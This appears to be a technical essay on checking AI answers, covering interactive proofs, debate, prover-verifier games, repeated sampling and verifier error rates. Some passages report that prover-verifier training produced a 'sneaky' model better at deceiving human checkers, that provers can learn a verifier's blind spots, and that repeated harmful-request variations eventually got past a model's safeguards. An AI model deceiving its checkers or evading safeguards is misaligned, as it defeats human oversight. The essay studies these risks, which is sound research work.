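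All this assumes that the verifier has an exact description of the computation. Many tasks we would like to give AI models depend partly on human judgment, such as whether a contract clause is acceptable. Complexity theorists treat such judgments as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions but can't be written as a formula. An interactive proof *relativizes* if it still works when the computation can use any oracle. Shamir's doesn't, because it has to turn the whole computation into polynomials. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) quotes the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that results on interactive proofs have to relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

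*Debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, avoids the problem by adding a second prover. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and each tries to direct the verifier to a step where the other is wrong, so the verifier has to judge only that step. Their theorem about debate does relativize. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras later gave a doubly-efficient version. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024), under suitable assumptions this version can verify any polynomial-time computation with a fixed number of human judgments, however long the computation is.

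Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two models of equal ability, at least one of which is truthful. This in turn assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. They propose a doubly-efficient proof with a single prover instead. No such proof can work for every computation with an oracle, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan have shown, because the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers. Chen and colleagues therefore set conditions:

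- The verifier has a short, exact description of the computation, apart from the oracle's judgments, and the computation takes polynomial time.
- The computation is *robust*, meaning that for every input, the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change.
- If it isn't robust, the oracle must be a polynomial of low degree that the verifier can evaluate at any point. We can extend a database in this way, but a person can't answer at points that correspond to no real question.

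In the simplest protocol for robust computations, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the complete list of judgments, which prevents it from changing the list later. It then proves that these judgments lead to the claimed result. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and asks the human those questions. For ε = 1%, this is 200 questions, whether the computation uses ten thousand judgments or ten million. If more than 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance that all 200 questions miss the errors is at most about 13%, and repeating the protocol lowers it. This version is sound only against provers that can't break the cryptography, while other versions are sound against any prover but require more work from the verifier.

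The robustness condition is hard to meet. Chen and colleagues use a long legal contract as their motivating example, but if a contract is acceptable only when every clause is, changing one judgment can change the result. They suggest asking several people and taking the majority, but here that takes more human judgments than checking every clause once. Suppose five people judge each of 1,000 clauses. Changing three of the 5,000 answers can reverse the verdict on one clause and therefore the whole result, so ε must be below 0.06%. The verifier then needs more than 3,300 human judgments, while judging every clause once takes only 1,000. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested their protocols in practice, and they list finding realistic tasks that meet the robustness condition as future work.

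Defenders of debate can answer that a second prover lets a protocol handle computations that no single-prover protocol can. They have also worked on the assumption about refuting lies, which fails when a dishonest debater builds an argument whose flaw is too hard to find. In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as its opponent. But it assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of individual claims, a condition similar to robustness.

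Experiments on debate have had mixed results. The usual baseline is *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for one answer, whether or not it is correct. Hammond and Adam-Day report that a 2024 comparison by Kenton and colleagues found debate better than consultancy, but only slightly better than letting the judge decide alone.

### Models that learn to prove their answers

Even when a suitable proof system exists, an AI model has to learn to use it. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train *Self-Proving models*, which give an answer and then prove it to a fixed verifier that people have designed and analyzed. The verifier's soundness holds for every question and every prover, but the model's *verifiability*, its ability to convince the verifier, is measured only on average over questions drawn from some distribution. If the verifier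 rejects an answer, they advise finding a better model or generating another answer, as in the retry loop of the conversion theorem.

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* proposes two training methods. In *transcript learning*, the model imitates records of conversations in which the verifier accepted. In *reinforcement learning from verifier feedback*, it produces its own answers and proofs and learns from those that the verifier accepts. In the paper's test, a small model had to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer correct. According to a summary on the website Paper Notes, the best method was transcript learning with annotated transcripts, which reached a verifiability of 96%. The remaining 4% cause no false acceptances, since a correct checker for this problem never accepts a wrong divisor. Some of them may be right answers with a wrong proof. Because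 the 96% is an average, though, there may be pairs of numbers on which retrying never succeeds.

Most questions people ask language models have no hand-built verifier, so other researchers train the verifier too. In a *prover-verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, one network learns to write convincing proofs while another learns to judge them. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics using models from the GPT-4 family. They rewarded a large model for convincing solutions, which had to be correct when it played a "helpful" role and wrong when it played a "sneaky" one. A smaller model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones, and the two models took turns training over several rounds.

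As training progressed, the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time to check each solution judged the helpful solutions more accurately but the sneaky ones less accurately. The training made correct answers easier to check, but it also produced a model that was better at deceiving people.

This training also reduced accuracy, an effect Kirchner and colleagues call a *legibility tax*. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the accuracy of the model trained this way at 60%, compared with 80% for one trained only to be correct. The gap was larger in their own experiment with Llama 2, a much weaker model, where the accuracies were 22.3% and 57.0%.

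Kim and Lee avoid most of this loss of accuracy by dividing the work. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the final answer. The translator earns a reward for convincing the verifier when the answer is right and a penalty when it is wrong. This system was correct 56.9% of the time, almost exactly as often as the solver alone. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. They also suggest that the original method may have done badly partly because their model had no room to reason before writing its proof.

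### When the verifier is a trained network or a person

A trained verifier has no proven bound on its false acceptance rate. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an equilibrium of their game, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy, gives perfect completeness and soundness. But the proof assumes that the prover can follow any strategy, and they acknowledge that training real networks is not guaranteed to reach such an equilibrium. They instead measure how often the verifier accepts wrong solutions from a limited set of attacks, while full soundness would also cover attacks that nobody has tried.

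Hammond and Adam-Day show that the theory is also fragile. In a game where the prover sends a single message, they find cases in which an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system once some restrictions on the players' strategies are relaxed. They propose protocols with several rounds of questions to overcome this. They also note that training usually minimizes a verifier's average error, while safety depends on the worst case. A verifier that is right 99% of the time offers little protection against a prover that has learned to produce the cases it gets wrong.

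Some guarantees still hold when the verifier is a person who makes mistakes, provided we know how often. The theorems about debate and about Chen and colleagues' protocols treat human judgments as correct by definition. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) allow for errors. Suppose that a correctly performed check passes a false claim with probability at most q, and that the person performs each check correctly with probability at least c. Then a false claim passes each check with probability at most 1 − c(1 − q). The person accepts the claim once enough checks have passed and rejects it as soon as one fails. Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule keeps the probability of accepting a false claim below a chosen limit, however the model adapts its answers.

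How useful this is depends on the strength of each check. In the running example, a conference schedule must meet twenty requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once, and each check tests one requirement chosen at random. A schedule with a single conflict passes a check with probability 0.95. If the organizer performs 90% of checks correctly, that probability rises to 0.955, and the schedule must pass 66 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad one below 5%. Checking all twenty requirements once would be less work. Freivalds' check of a matrix product is much stronger because a wrong product passes only half the time, so six rounds are enough under the same assumptions.

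Each extra check also adds a chance that a human mistake will cause a true claim to be rejected. Even if the model makes no mistakes, the guaranteed probability of accepting a correct matrix product after six rounds is 0.9⁶, or 53%. For a correct schedule after 66 rounds, it is about 0.1%.

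## When the model never finds a correct answer

The first two premises of the conversion theorem are a positive success rate on every question and fresh randomness in every attempt. For AI models, the first premise is often in doubt even when the model's average benchmark score is high.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows that a model's average success rate can overstate how much retrying helps. It uses stored answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, to 128 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. The model solves a problem 27% of the time on average. If it had that success rate on every problem, it would solve 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or 96%, of them within ten attempts. Its actual success rates give only 61%, because it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

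*Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) studied systems that draw 64 answers and return the one a verifier scores highest. Typically, about three quarters of the variance in whether that answer was right came from differences between questions, and a quarter came from chance in which answers were drawn.

### How coverage grows with more attempts

*Coverage* is the share of questions for which at least one of n attempts is correct. If the verifier makes no mistakes, it is also the share that retrying can answer correctly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage with up to 10,000 attempts per question in *Large Language Monkeys*. On MATH, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% at 100 attempts to 98.4% at 10,000. Some of the rarest successes may be lucky guesses, since the check compares only final answers, many of which are small whole numbers.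 On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, another model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. But the Pythia models, an older open family, solved none of the CodeContests programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

For a single question, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with every attempt. The share of unsolved questions in a benchmark usually shrinks much more slowly, by roughly the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. This is a *power law*, k^−α. On MATH, the unsolved share fell from 17.1% to 1.6% as the number of attempts grew a hundredfold, so α is about 0.5.

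Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained why the share of unsolved questions falls slowly even though the chance of failing any one question falls fast. After k attempts, the model has solved most questions with a success rate p well above 1/k and few with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of questions with p below 1/k, which falls slowly if many questions have success rates near zero. They proved that, under mild assumptions, the power law with exponent α appears exactly when the density of success rates near zero is proportional to p^(α − 1). An exception supports this explanation. In an experiment that tried many variations of harmful requests to get past models' safeguards, every request eventually succeeded against Llama 3 8B. No request had a success rate near zero, and the share of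 failures fell faster than any power law.

### Infinite expected waiting time

The *Beta distribution* is a convenient model of how success rates vary between questions. Its density at success rate p is proportional to p^(α − 1)(1 − p)^(β − 1), and its mean is α/(α + β). For a given mean, a smaller α means that more questions have success rates near zero.

A question with success rate p takes 1/p attempts on average. To find the average over all questions, we multiply the density by 1/p and integrate. This lowers the exponent of p by one, so the result is a ratio of two Beta integrals, where B(α, β) is the integral of p^(α − 1)(1 − p)^(β − 1) from 0 to 1:

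B(α − 1, β)/B(α, β) = (α + β − 1)/(α − 1)

The formula holds only when α is above 1. If α is 1 or less, so many questions have success rates near zero that the integral is infinite. The four cases below all have an average success rate of 0.2.

| Success rates | Mean attempts needed | Unsolved after 10 | Unsolved after 100 | Unsolved after 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on every question | 5 | 10.7% | practically 0 | practically 0 |
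| Beta(2, 8) | 9 | 21.1% | 0.6% | 0.007% |
| Beta(1, 4) | infinite | 28.6% | 3.8% | 0.4% |
| Beta(0.5, 2) | infinite | 38.8% | 13.2% | 4.2% |

Under Beta(0.5, 2), every question has a positive success rate, so retrying eventually solves it, even though the mean number of attempts is infinite. The average grows without limit as we add questions, because sooner or later one is hard enough to outweigh all the others. In a list of 100 questions, if 99 have a success rate of 0.2 and one has a rate of one in a million, the average is about 10,000 attempts. Since γ can't be larger than the smallest success rate, the theorem's bound of (T + t)/γ is too loose to be useful here.

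Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimate α at 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and report that values below 1 are more common. They also calculate that if success rates start out as Beta(α, β), those of the questions still unsolved after n attempts follow Beta(α, β + n), so the next attempt succeeds with probability α/(α + β + n). For Beta(0.5, 2), this is 20% on the first attempt, 2.2% after twenty failures and 0.5% after a hundred. Someone who has failed a hundred times needs about 300 more attempts for an even chance of success.

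### What zero successes can tell us

More recent models' success rates also vary widely from task to task. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) gave three models 32 attempts at each of a range of command-line tasks, such as repairing code or configuring a system. On the easier of two task sets, GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, succeeded on an average of 72.8% of attempts and solved 92.0% of the tasks at least once. If the tasks had all been equally hard, two attempts at each would have been enough to solve 92.6%. On the harder set, Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough for a personal computer, succeeded on an average of 21.6% of attempts and never solved 39 of the 89 tasks.

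*Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking work, gave each model eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Opus passed six tasks on every attempt, eleven on some and eight on none. Gemini passed 19 on some but not all attempts and six on none. Opus is more consistent, but a user with a sound verifier and eight attempts per task would complete 19 tasks with Gemini and 17 with Opus.

A question the model has never answered correctly may still have a positive success rate. If all n attempts fail, we can usually conclude only that the success rate p is probably below 3/n, because a higher rate would produce n straight failures less than 5% of the time. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) describes a small coding agent that failed 83 of 128 tasks in all eight runs. It notes that a task with a success rate of one in ten has a 43% chance of failing all eight.

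*Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) selected problems that a model had failed 128 times out of 128 and drew 128 new answers to each. The model solved about 19% of them. A power law with α = 0.3 would predict this, since doubling the number of attempts would leave 2^−0.3, or 81%, of these problems unsolved.

Longer runs without success are stronger evidence that the model can't solve a problem, but they don't prove it either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Coverage rose from 29% to 46%, with each doubling of the number of runs adding less than the one before. Epoch AI then gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and it solved none. According to the article, GPT-5 could still have a small success rate on these problems. If a problem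 takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, p is one in 1,024, and an even chance of success takes about 709 attempts.

Sometimes the problem itself contains an error. If the answer key is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct answer, and retrying can't help. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how many problems were out of reach allowed for errors in 10% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42%.

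### Attempts that repeat a mistake

Ordinary sampling satisfies the second premise because each attempt uses new random bits, but new bits don't guarantee a new approach. If the correct answer depends on something the model has learned incorrectly, every attempt may fail for the same reason. The premise still holds in that case, but p is close to zero.

Reusing work from earlier attempts can leave later attempts with no chance of success. Suppose an agent starts by making a plan, and one plan in five is good. A good plan leads to a correct answer half the time, and a bad one never does. If the agent makes a new plan for each attempt, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.1, and the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 88%. If it keeps its first plan, that chance is at most 20%. Bae (2026) notes in *Give Up to Get More* that failures are also less informative when attempts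 are correlated. Twenty failures with the same plan may show only that the plan was bad.

### Switching models

A question that one model never answers correctly may be easy for another. On one of Suvarna and colleagues' tasks, Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 attempts and GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26. Newer models also keep solving problems that older ones couldn't. QbitAI (2026) reports in *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest level.

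Switching to a model of similar strength helps less, because it tends to fail on the same questions. Iyengar compared Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Gemma-7B on the 128 MATH problems and found a correlation of 0.80 between their success rates. On 38 of the problems, both models succeeded less than 5% of the time. Dividing the attempts between the two models raised coverage by 1.6 points, compared with the 5 points expected if their failures had been independent.

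Iyengar also proves when adding a second model helps. If model A has N attempts, each question counts in proportion to (1 − p)^N, the chance that they all fail. Giving some of those attempts to model B raises coverage only if B does better than A on the questions that count most. B's performance on questions that A has almost certainly solved hardly matters.

Many different systems can fail on the same problems. Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems resolved. Epoch AI found the same pattern when it pooled its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model. Together the groups solved 165 of 290 problems, but 140 of those were solved by more than one group. The 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other group did. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems, probably because it was the only system that could search the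 web. A new source of information may therefore help more than another model with the same tools.

In other cases, a mix of models does noticeably better than repeated runs of one model. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether models can turn programming problems into formal specifications. Three runs of one model together solved 439 of the 581 problems, while three different frontier models together solved 486.

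Using the same model differently can also help. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave several AI systems ten research problems in mathematics. GPT-6 Astra solved seven on its own for $36. ProofCouncil, which runs on the same model but uses much more computing, solved nine for $1,888.

### Moving on to other questions

Someone with many questions to answer can leave a hard one for later. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of solving each of nine questions on any attempt and can't solve a tenth, and nobody knows which is which. If we take the questions in random order and retry each one until it is solved, we get stuck when we reach the impossible one. On average we will have solved 4.5 of the other nine by then, and a larger budget won't change that. If we give every unsolved question one attempt per round instead, seven rounds solve 8.9 of them on average and take about 25 attempts.

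Meir and colleagues call the second policy *Reset-and-Discard*. They prove that giving each question one attempt at a time is optimal among policies that use independent attempts and have no advance information about the questions. Each failure makes a question look harder, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a question with fewer failures. With this policy and a large supply of questions, the number solved grows in proportion to the budget. If we instead retry each question until it is solved, and α is below 1, the number grows only as the budget to the power α. For α = 0.34, we then solve only 2.2 times as many questions with ten times the budget.

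On SWE-bench Lite, Reset-and-Discard reached the same coverage with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts. Much of this saving arises because the alternative is weak, since few people would keep retrying one question indefinitely while others wait. The policy gets the easy questions solved sooner but doesn't make the hard ones easier, and it doesn't help someone with only one question. Meir and colleagues suggest running a small model this way first, then sending only the unsolved questions to a larger one.

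### Dividing a budget

Sometimes we have to decide in advance how many attempts each question gets. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of having solved a question after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and one more attempt raises it by p(1 − p)^k. This *marginal value* is largest when p = 1/(k + 1). After nine attempts, a tenth adds 3.9 percentage points if p is 0.1. It adds only about 0.1 points if p is 0.5, because the question is almost certainly solved already, or if p is 0.001, because the tenth attempt is so unlikely to succeed.

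The best division of attempts therefore gives the most to questions of intermediate difficulty and may give none to the hardest. Bae surveyed 221 papers on dividing computing between questions and found at least 13 that give the hardest questions the most attempts. One rule of this kind gives each question enough attempts to reach a chosen chance of success, up to a cap. Using the true success rates and an average of 16 attempts per question, it achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal division on the easier workloads, but at most 13% on the hard ones.

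With a verifier, we can choose the next question after seeing each result. If we know nothing that distinguishes the questions in advance, the best policy is again to take the unsolved ones in turn. Bae found that using past results from a related model can improve on this considerably. In the most striking case, Pythia-1.4B worked on MATH with a budget of 16 attempts per problem, and the past results came from the larger Pythia-6.9B. Bae used them to form a *prior*, an initial estimate of how likely each success rate was for each problem. Thompson sampling then drew a random success rate for each unsolved problem from the current estimates, tried the problem with the highest draw, and updated that problem's estimate after each failure. This raised the share of problems solved from 14% to 27%.

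Different models tend to struggle with the same problems. This limits the gain from switching models, but it is useful here because one model's record predicts another's. The prediction has to be reasonably accurate, though. Thompson sampling stopped helping when the rank correlation (a measure of how well two orderings agree) between the prior and the true success rates fell to between 0.3 and 0.4. When stronger models rated the problems' difficulty from the text alone, their ratings had rank correlations of 0.36 to 0.40 with the Pythia models' success rates and added at most 1.7 points.

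A model's own forecast of its success is also unreliable. Qwen3.5-9B had forecast an 88% chance of success on the task it failed 32 times, and its forecasts on the easier task set were 38 percentage points too high on average.

Even a good prior can reduce the number of questions solved when most are easy. In one test on newer models, taking the questions in turn solved 91% of them. Thompson sampling with a prior from past results solved 4.2 percentage points fewer because it made fewer attempts at the few hard questions left. Bae reduced such losses by mixing the prior with one that treats all questions alike. The method also needs past results on the same questions. Developers often have these when they retest models on a fixed benchmark, but users with new questions don't. Bae has not tested the method on frontier models.

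### When to stop

With a sound verifier, we stop at the first accepted answer. If we know p and the first attempt was worth making, then after a failure the next one is too. We have a reason to give up only if we are uncertain about p.

Suppose a correct answer is worth $50, an attempt costs $1, and success rates follow Beta(0.5, 2). After n failures, the next attempt is worth $50 × 0.5/(2.5 + n) on average. That is $1.02 after 22 failures and $0.98 after 23, so we should abstain after 23. Each further failure would only lower the value, so there is no reason to continue in the hope that it will recover. With this rule, we would abstain on about 27% of questions. If other questions are waiting, we should switch earlier, as soon as one of them offers a better chance for the same dollar. (With an unsound verifier, continuing also increases the risk of accepting a wrong answer, especially on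 questions that the model can't solve.)

On the hardest problems, the system usually abstains. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI's October 2026 release covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems that the company had given its model. If the unsuccessful attempts used as much computing per problem as the successful ones, all the attempts together used about eleven times as much as the successes alone.

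In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to write a proof or disproof that the proof checker Lean would accept. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of the problems, and the other models solved none. These failures did not show that the problems were out of reach, because by the end of October Epoch AI listed 17 of the 68 as solved, counting solutions by people as well as by AI.

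Systems also need an incentive to abstain. If a wrong answer scores no lower than no answer, guessing can raise a system's score but never lower it. First Proof therefore introduced negative marks for wrong answers in its October test, to encourage systems to return nothing when they had no correct solution.

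## What happens when the verifier makes mistakes

With a sound verifier, a system that can't find a correct answer returns nothing. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, the same system eventually returns one of them. Verifiers also reject correct answers, but this usually does less harm.

### False rejections

If the verifier never accepts a wrong answer and accepts a correct one with probability τ, each attempt ends the retry loop with probability τp, where p is the probability that an attempt is correct. The expected number of attempts therefore rises from 1/p to 1/(τp). With p = 0.2, a verifier that rejects one correct answer in ten raises the average from 5 attempts to about 5.6.

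The loop never ends if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, as it does when the answer key is wrong. False rejections also matter when there is no time for another attempt. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, an AI model rated how likely each proposed fix was to work. With one attempt per issue, discarding the fixes rated below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

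### The ceiling on precision

Each attempt has three possible outcomes. The verifier accepts a correct answer with probability τp, accepts a wrong one with probability f(1 − p), or rejects the answer and the loop continues. When the loop does stop, the probability that it has stopped at a correct answer is

precision = τp/(τp + f(1 − p))

The number of earlier rejections doesn't appear in this formula because every attempt at the question has the same probabilities. More attempts raise the chance that the loop returns an answer, but not the chance that a returned answer is correct. Iyengar writes the probability of returning a correct answer within N attempts as the precision times 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts an attempt. As N grows, this probability approaches the precision but never exceeds it.

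The formula is simpler in terms of odds. Before the check, the odds that an answer is right are p to 1 − p, and acceptance multiplies them by τ/f. With τ = 0.9 and f = 0.05, the multiplier is 18. If p is 0.5, even odds become 18 to 1, a probability of about 95%. If p is 0.01, odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, a probability of about 15%.

| Success rate p | Precision | Average attempts until the loop stops | The same with f = 0 |
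|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| 0.2 | 82% | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 0.1 | 67% | 7.4 | 11.1 |
| 0.01 | 15% | 17.1 | 111 |
| 0 | 0% | 20 | never stops |

On hard questions the loop stops much sooner than it would with a sound verifier, because it usually stops at a wrong answer.

Once f is above zero, false rejections lower precision too, since halving τ reduces the odds as much as doubling f. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) shows that the benefit of checking depends on the difference τ − f, known as Youden's index. In the notation used here, taking the first accepted answer instead of the first answer raises the chance of being right by p(1 − p)(τ − f)/s. Checking therefore helps only if the verifier is more likely to accept a correct answer than a wrong one. The index alone doesn't settle which of two verifiers is better, because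 a low f matters more than a high τ for hard questions. For example, a verifier with τ = 0.86 and f = 0.01 has the same index as the one in the table, but at p = 0.01 its precision is 46% instead of 15%.

Freivalds' check of a matrix product sometimes accepts a wrong answer, but twenty rounds bring the probability of accepting one below one in a million. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by more than a million. Precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, is therefore at least 99.99% even if only one attempt in a hundred is correct. If only one in a million is correct, precision may be as low as 51%, and ten more rounds raise it to 99.9%. Rerunning software tests doesn't raise precision this way, because they give the same result each time. When one attempt in a hundred is correct, reaching 99% precision requires a verifier that is about 9,800 times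 as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. Even a verifier that accepts every correct answer can then accept only about one in 9,800 wrong answers.

Limiting the number of attempts also limits the risk. The chance of accepting a wrong answer within N attempts is at most N times f, where f is the chance that the verifier accepts a given wrong answer. With twenty rounds of Freivalds' check per attempt, the risk over a thousand attempts is below 0.1%, even if the generator is never right. With f = 0.05, this bound reaches 100% after twenty attempts, so it no longer guarantees anything.

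### Why more attempts can lower precision

For a single question, precision stays the same however many attempts we allow. Across a mix of questions it can fall, because the easy ones finish early and later attempts go to the hard ones.

Suppose a model has a success rate of 0.5 on 50 questions and 0 on another 50. The verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. After one attempt at each question, it has accepted 25 correct answers and 1.5 wrong ones on average. With more attempts, the averages are:

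| Attempts allowed per question | Correct answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 73.5 | 94% |
| 5 | 47.6 | 5.8 | 46.6 | 89% |
| 10 | 49.0 | 10.1 | 40.9 | 83% |
| 100 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 6.6 | 53% |
| Unlimited | 49.0 | 51.0 | 0 | 49% |

Going from ten attempts to a hundred adds 34 wrong answers and almost no correct ones. With unlimited attempts, every question gets an answer, including the 50 the model can't solve.

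An answer that took more attempts is therefore less likely to be right. In this example, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 94% of the time, one accepted on the fifth 60%, and one accepted on the tenth less than 5%. *Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar trend in mathematics. Human experts re-examined solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, and judged 28% of them wrong on problems that had needed two attempts, 35% on those that had needed three or four, and 49% on those that had needed five to eight. Some of these solutions may have reached the right final answer by faulty reasoning, which matters more for training a model, as the study aimed to do, than for someone who only needs the answer. Two AI judges found far fewer errors than the experts, but the share of solutions they judged wrong also roughly doubled from the easiest group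 to the hardest.

### Weaker models and imperfect tests

The best-known study of retrying with an unreliable verifier is Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan's *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They asked whether a weak model that retries until its code passes the tests can match a stronger model's first attempt. Their verifier was the original tests from HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. They then checked whether the accepted programs were correct by running them on HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. They did the same with MBPP, a similar set of tasks, and its extended version. Most models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task.

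Weaker models had a larger share of passing programs that failed the extended tests. The relationship was nearly linear across several model families, including Llama 3.1, Cohere's Command models and GPT-4o. For some weak models, even the programs that passed the original tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. These models can't catch up with GPT-4o however many times they retry, because on any given question, more attempts don't make a passing program more likely to be correct.

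Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct. One task, for example, asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that also rounded them down to whole numbers passed, because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Wrong programs that passed also tended to be worse written, following instructions on naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did.

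Stroebl and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the extended tests. If those tests also miss errors, precision is lower than they report. They also left out 14 HumanEval tasks on which some programs passed the extended tests but failed the original ones, so in effect their verifier made no false rejections. The models they tested date from 2024 or earlier, and today's models solve most of these tasks on the first attempt. The precision formula applies to newer models too, but the measured error rates may not.

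### Stronger models and a fixed verifier

Iyengar revisited this result in October 2026, using the programs that Stroebl and colleagues had released for HumanEval and MBPP. He also ran 80,403 programs written for CodeContests, using each problem's public tests as the verifier and its full set of tests to determine whether a program was correct. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false acceptance rate f rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, with a rank correlation of 0.97. The correlation was 0.95 across ten models on MBPP, and f also rose with ability on CodeContests.

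Iyengar presents this as a replication. It seems to contradict the earlier finding because the two studies use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues measured the share of *passing* programs that are wrong, which falls as models improve, while Iyengar measured the share of *wrong* programs that pass, which rises. Both can happen at once. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests pass 31% of its wrong programs, while a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests pass 1.5% of its wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, about 3% of the strong model's passing programs are wrong, compared with about 12% of the weak model's. The strong model's wrong programs are harder to catch, probably because they are closer to being right, but there are far fewer of them.

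For verifiers that give a score, Iyengar found that adjusting the threshold removes the effect. He compared two Llama models on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, using 19 *reward models* (AI models trained to score answers). With the same threshold for both Llama models, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often than the smaller one's. The reward models scored the larger model's answers higher overall, whether right or wrong. When he set a separate threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often, about what chance would produce. A test suite that only passes or fails a program has no threshold to adjust. With either kind of verifier, users need to measure the false acceptance rate again when they change models.

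### When to stop if wrong answers are costly

In the previous section, giving up made sense because attempts cost money. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, stopping can make sense even when attempts are free.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs c, and abstaining earns nothing. The expected value of one more attempt is

τp − c·f(1 − p)

This is positive when the odds that an accepted answer is right, p/(1 − p) × τ/f, are greater than c. With τ = 0.9, f = 0.05 and c = 4, the success rate p must be above 18%. If we know p, the value doesn't change between attempts, so we should either continue until the verifier accepts something or not start.

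If we don't know p and τ is greater than f, each rejection makes it more likely that the question is harder than we thought. The odds that an answer accepted on the next attempt is right therefore fall with every rejection, and we should stop when they drop below c, the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. In the example with 50 solvable and 50 impossible questions, the odds are 16.7 to 1 on the first attempt and 10, 5.6, 2.9, 1.5 and 0.8 to 1 on the next five. We should make up to five attempts if c is 1, up to three if it is 4, and only one if it is 12. If c is 20, we shouldn't try at all.

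Stroebl and colleagues tested such trade-offs on their HumanEval data. They gave 1 point for a correct program and subtracted up to 8 for a wrong one that passed, then varied the maximum number of attempts from 1 to 200. When the penalty was four times the reward, the best maximum was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. Across their settings, it was often below ten, and it was zero when the penalty was high enough. But for the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best maximum was much higher when the penalty was low. They could not explain this difference.

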